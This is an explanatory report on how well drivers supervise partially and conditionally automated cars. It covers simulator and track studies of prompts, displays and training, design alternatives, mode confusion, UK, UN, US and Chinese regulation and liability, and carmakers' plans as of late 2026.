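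Drivers may not want to share the steering. In the survey, only 13 to 18% of each group said they preferred to be involved in it, while about two-thirds or more preferred to let the system handle it. There is also little steering to share on a straight motorway. A car could require drivers to take part continuously, but some might make small, automatic movements of the wheel while thinking about something else. On the Swedish test track, some drivers crashed with their hands on the wheel. The survey covers what drivers intend to do with their hands, and the researchers did not record where anyone looked, how they took over or whether they crashed.

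### Questions about the road

A car could also ask its driver questions that require attention to the traffic. *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (Shipman, 2025) describes two simulator experiments by Bai and Feng at North Carolina State University. Drivers heard a sound and saw a short question on a screen, such as whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance. Answering correctly takes some knowledge of the road, unlike nudging the wheel. It also gives a bored driver something to do.

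In each experiment, 24 people made six drives with partial automation and had to take over on every one. On two drives they were asked questions about driving, on two they were asked small-talk questions, such as whether they had eaten breakfast, and on two they were asked nothing. The car gave notice of the takeover on only one drive of each kind.

In the first experiment, people could do whatever side tasks they liked. When they were asked a question about driving roughly once a minute, they monitored the road better and took over from the car better. Bai's *Driving engagement in partially automated driving* reports that they also spent less time on side tasks and crashed less often in the simulator. According to Shipman, even small talk improved takeovers compared with no prompts. Feng thought this was because any question kept people's workload from falling too low, which fits Young and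 Stanton's theory about undemanding tasks.

In the second experiment, Bai and Feng paid people to solve anagrams on a phone. Everyone did worse, and the prompts made almost no difference. The money may have made the anagrams more absorbing than most phone use, but messages from friends and work can also be hard to ignore. The prompts therefore helped drivers who were only mildly distracted, but not those who most needed help.

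A driver can answer every question correctly without supervising the car. For example, someone who looks up for 2 seconds each minute to find the answer and spends the other 58 seconds on a phone would miss about 92% of failures that require a response within 3 seconds. Prompts can't help much unless drivers keep paying attention between questions, as those in the first experiment seem to have done.

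Questions every minute could also become tiresome on a daily commute. Drivers might learn to answer from memory, or switch the questions off if the car allows. Bai reports that some participants enjoyed the questions and felt more alert, but they had used them for only a few drives. A test lasting several weeks, like the one with Tesla's reminders, would show whether the benefit lasts.

### Showing what the car has detected

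A windscreen display can reveal a silent failure by showing what the car has detected or where it plans to go. The displays that Wang and colleagues tested increased drivers' awareness and trust.

However, the display helps only a driver who is looking. If the car has not drawn a box around a pedestrian, only a driver who has seen the pedestrian can tell. The boxes should therefore help most when drivers see an obstacle but expect the car to avoid it, as some did on the Swedish test track. They would help much less when a driver is reading or has not noticed the hazard.

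The experiment was also small for the number of conditions it covered. Wang and colleagues divided 48 drivers between four versions of the display, one with nothing extra, and between day and night, so each combination had an average of six people. In three of the six failures, the hazard was hidden at first, for example behind a parked car. All of the drivers had held a licence for at least two years and either owned a car with driver assistance or knew how it worked, so people new to the technology might not understand the boxes as well.

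*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) studied a different problem, drivers who take control without being asked. In complex urban settings, drivers switched the automation off less often when the car's assessment of the situation was shared with them, and they did not respond more slowly when they had to take over. This is an improvement if the car had been driving well when people interrupted it. But drivers of partially automated cars are supposed to intervene when the car is about to make a mistake, so fewer interventions are not always safer. The response times also do not show that drivers noticed more.

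A car can also display its confidence level. In the Nottingham fog emergency, drivers who could see how well the sensors were working got ready sooner. A 2024 experiment by Lee and Pitts found that showing the car's confidence in detecting obstacles can make takeovers safer. These displays suit gradual problems such as fog, which the car can measure. They are less useful when the software is wrong but its confidence level is high. If the software misses a pedestrian entirely, it has no detection to which it can assign a confidence level.

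Displays of this kind have improved drivers' awareness and takeovers in simulators. It is not known whether they prevent crashes on real roads, or whether owners would still look at them after a few months. The increase in trust could even reduce supervision, since the Japanese drivers whose trust rose more also tended to report more mind-wandering, though the link was weak.

### Teaching drivers to take over

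Training can teach drivers what the automation cannot do, persuade them that they are responsible, or give them practice. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared three training programmes in a fixed-base simulator in Guangzhou, China. The 48 participants were 22 on average, had held a licence for no more than a year, and had never used automated speed control or lane centring.

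Sixteen people learned only how to operate the system. Another 16 also discussed real crashes and learned about the system's limits, the effects of distraction and their legal responsibility. The last 16 had all of this training and also learned to stop the side task, scan the road and mirrors, take control and then keep watching the traffic. They rehearsed the takeover four times, with feedback on their speed and accuracy each time.

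Everyone then drove with conditional automation while doing arithmetic or a memory task on a screen. The car issued four takeover requests, with 6 or 10 seconds' notice, because of roadworks or fog. Takeover time ran from the request until the driver switched off the automation. The table compares the two fuller programmes with the basic one.

| Measure | Knowledge and responsibility | Knowledge, responsibility and practice |
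|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the side task before the request | 14.6 percentage points less | 22.8 percentage points less |
| Time looking at the road ahead before the request | 10.7 percentage points more | 13.1 percentage points more |
| Takeover time | 0.85 seconds shorter | 0.82 seconds shorter |
| Average distance from the centre of the lane | No significant difference | 11 centimetres less |
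| Trust in the automation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These effects are sizeable and occurred without any measurable loss of trust. Practice did not make takeovers any faster than the lessons alone did, but it led people to look more at the mirrors and roadsides and to find the takeovers less demanding. The researchers also credited practice with better lane keeping, but the difference between the groups with and without practice was not statistically significant.

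The experiment is only indirect evidence about supervision. Under conditional automation, drivers are allowed to look away, so those who did less arithmetic were giving up some of the free time the system is supposed to provide. Every takeover came with a spoken request, so the experiment did not test whether trained drivers would notice a failure that came without a warning. The Swedish researchers tested this, and some of their drivers crashed despite having taken a class about the car's limits.

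The content of training may matter as much as its length. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez in which people took over sooner after training that stressed their responsibility than after training that listed the system's limits. This could help explain why the briefing about limits in the Japanese experiment had so little effect.

In Guangzhou, people were tested right after the training, when they had just discussed fatal crashes and their own legal liability, so they may have been unusually careful. Nobody tested them again later, and an owner who takes such a course would soon have weeks of uneventful trips behind them. In Boston, two groups of drivers whose training had stressed the system's limits were doing more side tasks with the automation on by the second half of a month.

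## Should a car rely on a human supervisor at all?

A car should not need constant human supervision to be safe, because people cannot reliably provide it. But this does not show that partial automation is more dangerous than manual driving, and each alternative has its own problems.

### The argument against partial automation

In *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues argue that carmakers have given drivers an impossible job. The car drives itself most of the time, but a person must stay alert throughout in case it fails. Some people will inevitably lapse, and the researchers think we should call this a design error, not a driver error. The argument against this kind of design has three premises:

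1. Good automation leads people to look away.
2. People who keep watching still miss some failures.
3. Drivers who have to recover need longer than an emergency allows.

If all three are true, a design that depends on constant supervision seems unsafe.

Banks and colleagues based their case partly on video of the 12 people who drove a Tesla on English motorways in Eriksson's experiment. The car displayed a reminder after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel and added a tone 15 seconds later. Eleven of the 12 drivers got at least one reminder, and seven of the 20 reminders were followed by the tone. One driver seemed confused by the tone and took hold of the wheel only when the safety driver told them to, after 77 seconds.

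This is stronger evidence that people let go of the wheel than that they stop watching the road. The researchers had no eye tracker, and they saw only two drivers do three side tasks between them. One of them drank coffee for about 11 seconds with no hands on the wheel and did not seem to be paying attention to the road.

The wider evidence only partly supports the first premise. People in simulators looked away a lot when researchers allowed it, but studies on real roads have produced mixed results on whether drivers do more side tasks when using automation. The second premise has stronger support, since 28% of the drivers in two Swedish test-track experiments hit an obstacle even though they had been told to supervise.

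The third premise is true of only some emergencies. In the San Antonio crash, the stopped car would have been in view for about 12 seconds, which is ample time for most drivers who are watching the road to react. Recovery time matters most when a driver has looked away, or has seen the hazard and waited for the car to deal with it.

### Unsafe compared with what?

People also look at their phones when they drive by hand, and then nobody is steering. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that drivers of ordinary cars drink coffee too, though they argue that a driver with no hands on the wheel is less able to respond. That is true, but the driver also has to respond less often when the car keeps itself in its lane.

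A simple calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Call any moment when the car will crash unless someone or something acts a critical event. A person driving by hand misses a certain share of these. With partial automation, the car deals with most of them and the driver has to catch the rest. The two are equally safe when:

share the car must handle = 1 − (share missed by hand ÷ share missed when supervising)

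The figures below are illustrative. The 35% comes from the earlier example of a driver who looks away for 10 seconds at a time. The 53% comes from the version in which some drivers who are watching fail to act.

| Missed when driving by hand | Missed when supervising | Share the car must handle to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 80% |
| 2% | 35% | 94% |
| 2% | 53% | 96% |
| 5% | 35% | 86% |

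Someone can therefore supervise badly and still be safer than when driving by hand, if the car is good enough. Suppose the car handles 97 of 100 critical events. A supervisor who misses 35% of the other three misses about one, compared with two when driving by hand. But automation also makes errors that a person would not, such as following old lane markings towards a barrier. If it causes three extra events, the supervisor misses 35% of six, or 2.1, which is slightly more than when driving by hand.

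Nobody has measured these shares well enough to answer the question, and the crash data are too sparse to answer it directly. The comparison should also use a modern hand-driven car as the baseline, which may have automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings that catch some of a distracted driver's mistakes without taking over the steering.

The argument shows that human supervision is a weak safeguard, so a carmaker should not rely on it to make up for automation that often fails. It doesn't show that removing partial automation from today's cars would prevent crashes.

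### Four ways to design the car

#### Keep the driver driving

Banks and colleagues accept only two roles for a person in the car, driving and not driving. While someone is driving, they would let the car control the steering or the speed, but not both. The best argument for this is that a driver with a continuous task has to keep looking at the road. At Leeds, people who still had to steer watched hardly more film than when they drove manually.

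In the same experiment, people spent much more time watching films when the car steered and they controlled only their speed. This is evidence against treating steering and speed control as interchangeable. If the aim is to keep drivers' eyes on the road, it favours leaving the steering to them.

The main objection is that drivers get distracted anyway, and a car that is not steering for them may drift out of its lane when they do. Warnings and brief steering corrections would reduce this risk, but some drivers would lose help they value. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which summarises a *New York Times* report from September 2026, mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and believes the car prevented a collision with a pedestrian. However, the owner's poor night vision also makes it hard to supervise the car well at night.

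#### Keep partial automation and enforce attention

IIHS and the NTSB both take this position. IIHS wants stronger safeguards against inattention, and the NTSB wants cars to detect distraction better. Their best argument is that millions of people already drive cars with some of these functions, and better cameras and earlier reminders could make those cars safer before more capable automation is available.

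The main objection to relying on a human supervisor is that a car can make drivers watch the road but can't make them ready to act. Guy Mangiamele, who directs the vehicle-testing firm AMCI Testing, praised Tesla's progress but told the *New York Times* that the system would get something wrong at some point, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. He said that a driver who is not "100 percent aware" by then is a danger. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet 12 to 24 errors a year. Most people would not stay on guard for errors that rare, even though they are too frequent to ignore.

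#### Let the driver look away, with notice to return

General Motors is the most prominent carmaker now planning a car with conditional automation. Tyson Becker, who works on the company's autonomous vehicle strategy, said in *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) that drivers would be able to use a phone or laptop, take a meeting or watch a film. The best argument for conditional automation is that drivers no longer have to supervise the car while it drives itself, a task people do badly. A driver who reads a book is using the car as intended, and the car has to detect when it is reaching its limits and alert the driver in good time.

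But if the car fails without recognising it, probably nobody is watching. The supervisor in the earlier example caught 65% of these silent failures, while a driver who is reading catches almost none. A conditional system would therefore have to fail silently only about a third as often to match a partial system with that rather poor supervisor. The driver must also be able to take back control when notified, and some people fall asleep or ignore the notice.

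#### Wait until the car needs no driver

The other option Banks and colleagues accept is to go straight to SAE Level 4. A Level 4 car drives itself under set conditions and doesn't rely on anyone to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's already work this way in some cities. Mercedes-Benz now plans to skip conditional automation and reach Level 4 in its cars after 2030, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer.

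The best argument for a car with no supervisor is that its safety doesn't depend on how well a person supervises it. The main objection is that the car then has to be dependable on its own, which is hard to achieve and hard to prove. If human drivers have one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, a company would need to drive its cars about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that they were no worse. People will also keep driving other cars until these are affordable and work on most roads, and this position leaves open what to sell them in the meantime.

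### Cars that offer both partial and conditional automation

One car can have several of these designs, so the driver might have to watch the road on one stretch, be free to read on the next, and then have to watch again. Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about which mode the car is in, or knows the mode but not what it requires of them.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, studied this with 16 people on a city highway in Gothenburg, Sweden. Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that offered manual driving, partial automation and conditional automation. They operated the partial automation themselves, but in conditional mode a person hidden in the back seat drove the car. Each session lasted about 45 minutes. The conditional mode was available for about eight minutes in each direction, with four takeover requests.

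Before setting off, participants heard what each mode could do and what it required of them. Some still made mistakes:

| What happened | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Took hands off the wheel during partial automation, which required them on it | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel during conditional automation, which did not | 12 | 3 |
| Switched partial automation off without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
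| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Drivers also tried 19 times to switch on conditional automation where it wasn't available. Kim and colleagues put the number of drivers who did this at four in their text and fifteen in their table, so it isn't clear how common the mistake was.

The most dangerous of these mistakes is treating partial automation as if it were conditional. However, drivers who took their hands off the wheel had not necessarily confused the two. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if testing the system. Others may have known the rule and ignored it, or grown used to letting go in the conditional mode. Two of the three people who were unsure after a takeover had expected the car to return to partial automation, the mode they had used before. It had returned to manual driving, so the car was not steering itself. All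 three cases followed the driver's first takeover request, which suggests that people quickly learn what happens after a takeover.

Kim and colleagues did not test a car with only one kind of automation, so they could not show that offering both caused the errors. But they cite a 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they switched between partial and conditional automation than when they had partial automation alone.

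A clearer display might help. One of the two displays in Gothenburg showed a large picture of a hand on a wheel in the centre during partial automation. Drivers let go of the wheel 4 times with this display and 7 times with the other, which showed only a small icon, but these numbers are too small to rely on. Kim and colleagues argue that changing the display will not be enough, because part of the problem is the rules by which the car switches between modes. A car that always returned to the same mode after a takeover request would at least be easier to learn.

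Drivers can also think the automation is on when it is off. Four of the 12 Tesla drivers whom Banks and colleagues observed made this mistake with Autopilot. One had switched Autopilot off by nudging the wheel and left both hands hovering beside the wheel. In 2026, the American football coach Kyle Shanahan wrongly assumed that Tesla's Full Self-Driving was on, bent down to pick up a phone, and crashed into oncoming traffic. He had used the system for years, so experience does not always prevent the mistake.

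### What expert drivers do when they may look away

In a study published in 2026, Bazilinskyy and colleagues from Eindhoven, Delft and the Dutch driver-testing organisation asked what a competent user of conditional automation should do. They used a hidden driver to simulate an automated lane-keeping system that drove through traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Eight assessors who train driving examiners took part. According to the written instructions, they did not have to keep their eyes on the road while the system was on, but had to be ready to take over when asked.

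An experimenter with a concealed keyboard issued the takeover requests. Some were issued by rule, for example when the gap to the vehicle ahead exceeded five seconds. Others were for roadworks, tunnels or motorcycles, and a few came at random. Of the 88 requests, 34 were urgent, including four that had escalated from non-urgent ones. The assessors got a separate request about every seven minutes.

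The researchers used a language model to find themes in what the assessors said while driving, then checked the quotations against the recordings. Three other models produced broadly similar themes. When the car made a request, the assessors checked their mirrors and the space around the car. They wanted to know why the car had asked, and were puzzled when they could see no reason. They also wanted to be sure which mode the car was in.

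When the assessors took over without being asked, they often did so more out of courtesy than because of danger, as the car was driving too slowly or leaving a gap that would annoy other people. One assessor said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for them, though another briefly checked a phone.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues concluded that the assessors had treated conditional automation much like partial automation, because they kept watching the traffic. The researchers suggest that learner drivers should have to show they can supervise actively before they are allowed to use a system that lets them look away. They compare this to pilots, who must learn to fly by hand before they train on advanced autopilots.

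This is a reasonable standard for a driving test, but it doesn't predict what owners will do. One assessor attributed this alertness to the job, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. Requests came every few minutes, so watching continuously may also have been easier than repeatedly starting and stopping another activity. A Dutch driving test lasts about half an hour, so, as the researchers point out, it could not show whether someone stays alert on a long, dull trip.

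The study also raises the question of whether people need to supervise a conditionally automated car to take over well. If they do, the car hasn't freed them from much. The experiment doesn't show that they do, because no assessor had to take over after an hour of reading.

### Who has to watch, and who is liable?

Vehicle standards determine which automated driving systems a carmaker may sell, and national traffic and liability laws set out what the driver may do and who is legally responsible for a crash.

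UN Regulation 171, a vehicle standard for partial automation that came into force in September 2024, in effect adopts the enforced-attention position. The driver remains responsible for the driving, and the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation, on roads with controlled access and a physical barrier between directions of traffic. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that a 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a safe stop. More than 50 countries and other parties apply the regulation, which now also covers heavy vehicles.

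Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car is travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a supervisor therefore cannot qualify as self-driving, however well it drives, and its driver has the same duties as any other driver.

In an authorised self-driving car that may still need a person, whoever is in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". That person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and an authorised company is responsible instead. The immunity ends when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. Under a 2018 law, the insurer first pays victims for injuries and damage, and can then recover the money from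 whoever was at fault. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the 2024 act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no equivalent national system for approving automated cars. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told St. John and Householder that carmakers are "going state by state to get approvals". GM says the availability and permitted use of its planned system will depend on the state.

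In American courts, a driver's duty to watch the road does not necessarily protect a carmaker whose design or marketing encouraged the driver not to. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla said it would appeal. Carscoops therefore overstates the position in these courts when it writes that liability for a crash with partial automation rests solely on the driver.

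China has started with limited trials of conditional automation. In December 2025, its industry ministry conditionally approved two models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for specific roads in Chongqing and Beijing. The approval was for trials run by named operators, not for sales to the public. Drivers in China remain responsible for watching the road when they use partial automation.

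Most of these rules require the driver to supervise the car whenever it needs supervision. That requirement is clear, but it cannot make people better at supervising. Liability may have more effect on companies, because a company that is liable for how its car drives has a strong reason to restrict the system to conditions it can handle, though a very restricted system may be hard to sell.

### What carmakers are selling in late 2026

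Mercedes-Benz tried to sell such a system and has largely withdrawn it. Germany approved the system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. 快科技 reports that the company accepted full responsibility for crashes while the system was on. Drivers could use it only in motorway traffic jams, in daylight and good weather, and on mapped roads. The report gives its top speed as 64 km/h, though Germany later approved a version that could reach 95 km/h.

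Drive Pilot cost between €5,000 and €9,000 in Germany, or $2,500 a year in the United States. Neither the S-Class launched in January 2026 nor the revised EQS offers it. Burzer said that being first with a technology does not mean it meets customers' needs. Mercedes now emphasises a partial system that can change lanes, cross junctions and respond to traffic lights, but the driver must hold the wheel and watch the road.

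Other companies have also pulled back. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite press reports that BMW was dropping conditional automation from its updated 7 Series and that Stellantis had shelved its programme. They attribute the industry's retreat to weak demand, expensive hardware and narrow operating conditions. These reasons are mainly commercial, so the withdrawals are not evidence that drivers failed to take over safely.

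St. John and Householder report that no passenger car in production offered eyes-off driving in October 2026. They also report that several companies aim to introduce systems in 2028 that work at motorway speeds and on more roads than the earlier ones.

GM (2025) announced that its version would arrive in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. It is meant for highways and, according to TTNews' *GM Plans Autonomous SUV for 2028*, will switch off on local roads. On 21 October 2026, GM said it would extend the technology to some petrol-powered full-size SUVs and light pickups and that track testing had begun. It gave no dates for these models, according to EconoTimes (2026).

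GM supports its plan with the record of Super Cruise, its hands-free partial automation, which is available on more than 20 models. GM said in 2025 that customers had driven 700 million miles with the system "without a single reported crash attributed to the system". This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Super Cruise drivers must watch the road, so people may attribute a crash to the driver even when the automation made the first mistake. Drivers also caught some of the system's errors, which they won't do if they are watching a film.

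The company is testing takeovers in a simulator with a 360-degree view. Volunteers play Candy Crush, a phone game chosen because it absorbs them, and then have to take control. The researchers measure where people look, their heart rate and how long they need to take over. They want drivers to respond in time when asked, but also to leave the car alone when it can handle the situation. As in the university simulators, the volunteers know they are in no physical danger.

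Partial automation is spreading to more roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving still requires supervision, and so will the hands-free system Rivian is preparing for any well-marked street. Drivers who use these systems in towns will have to watch for pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, but most research on supervision has studied motorway driving.
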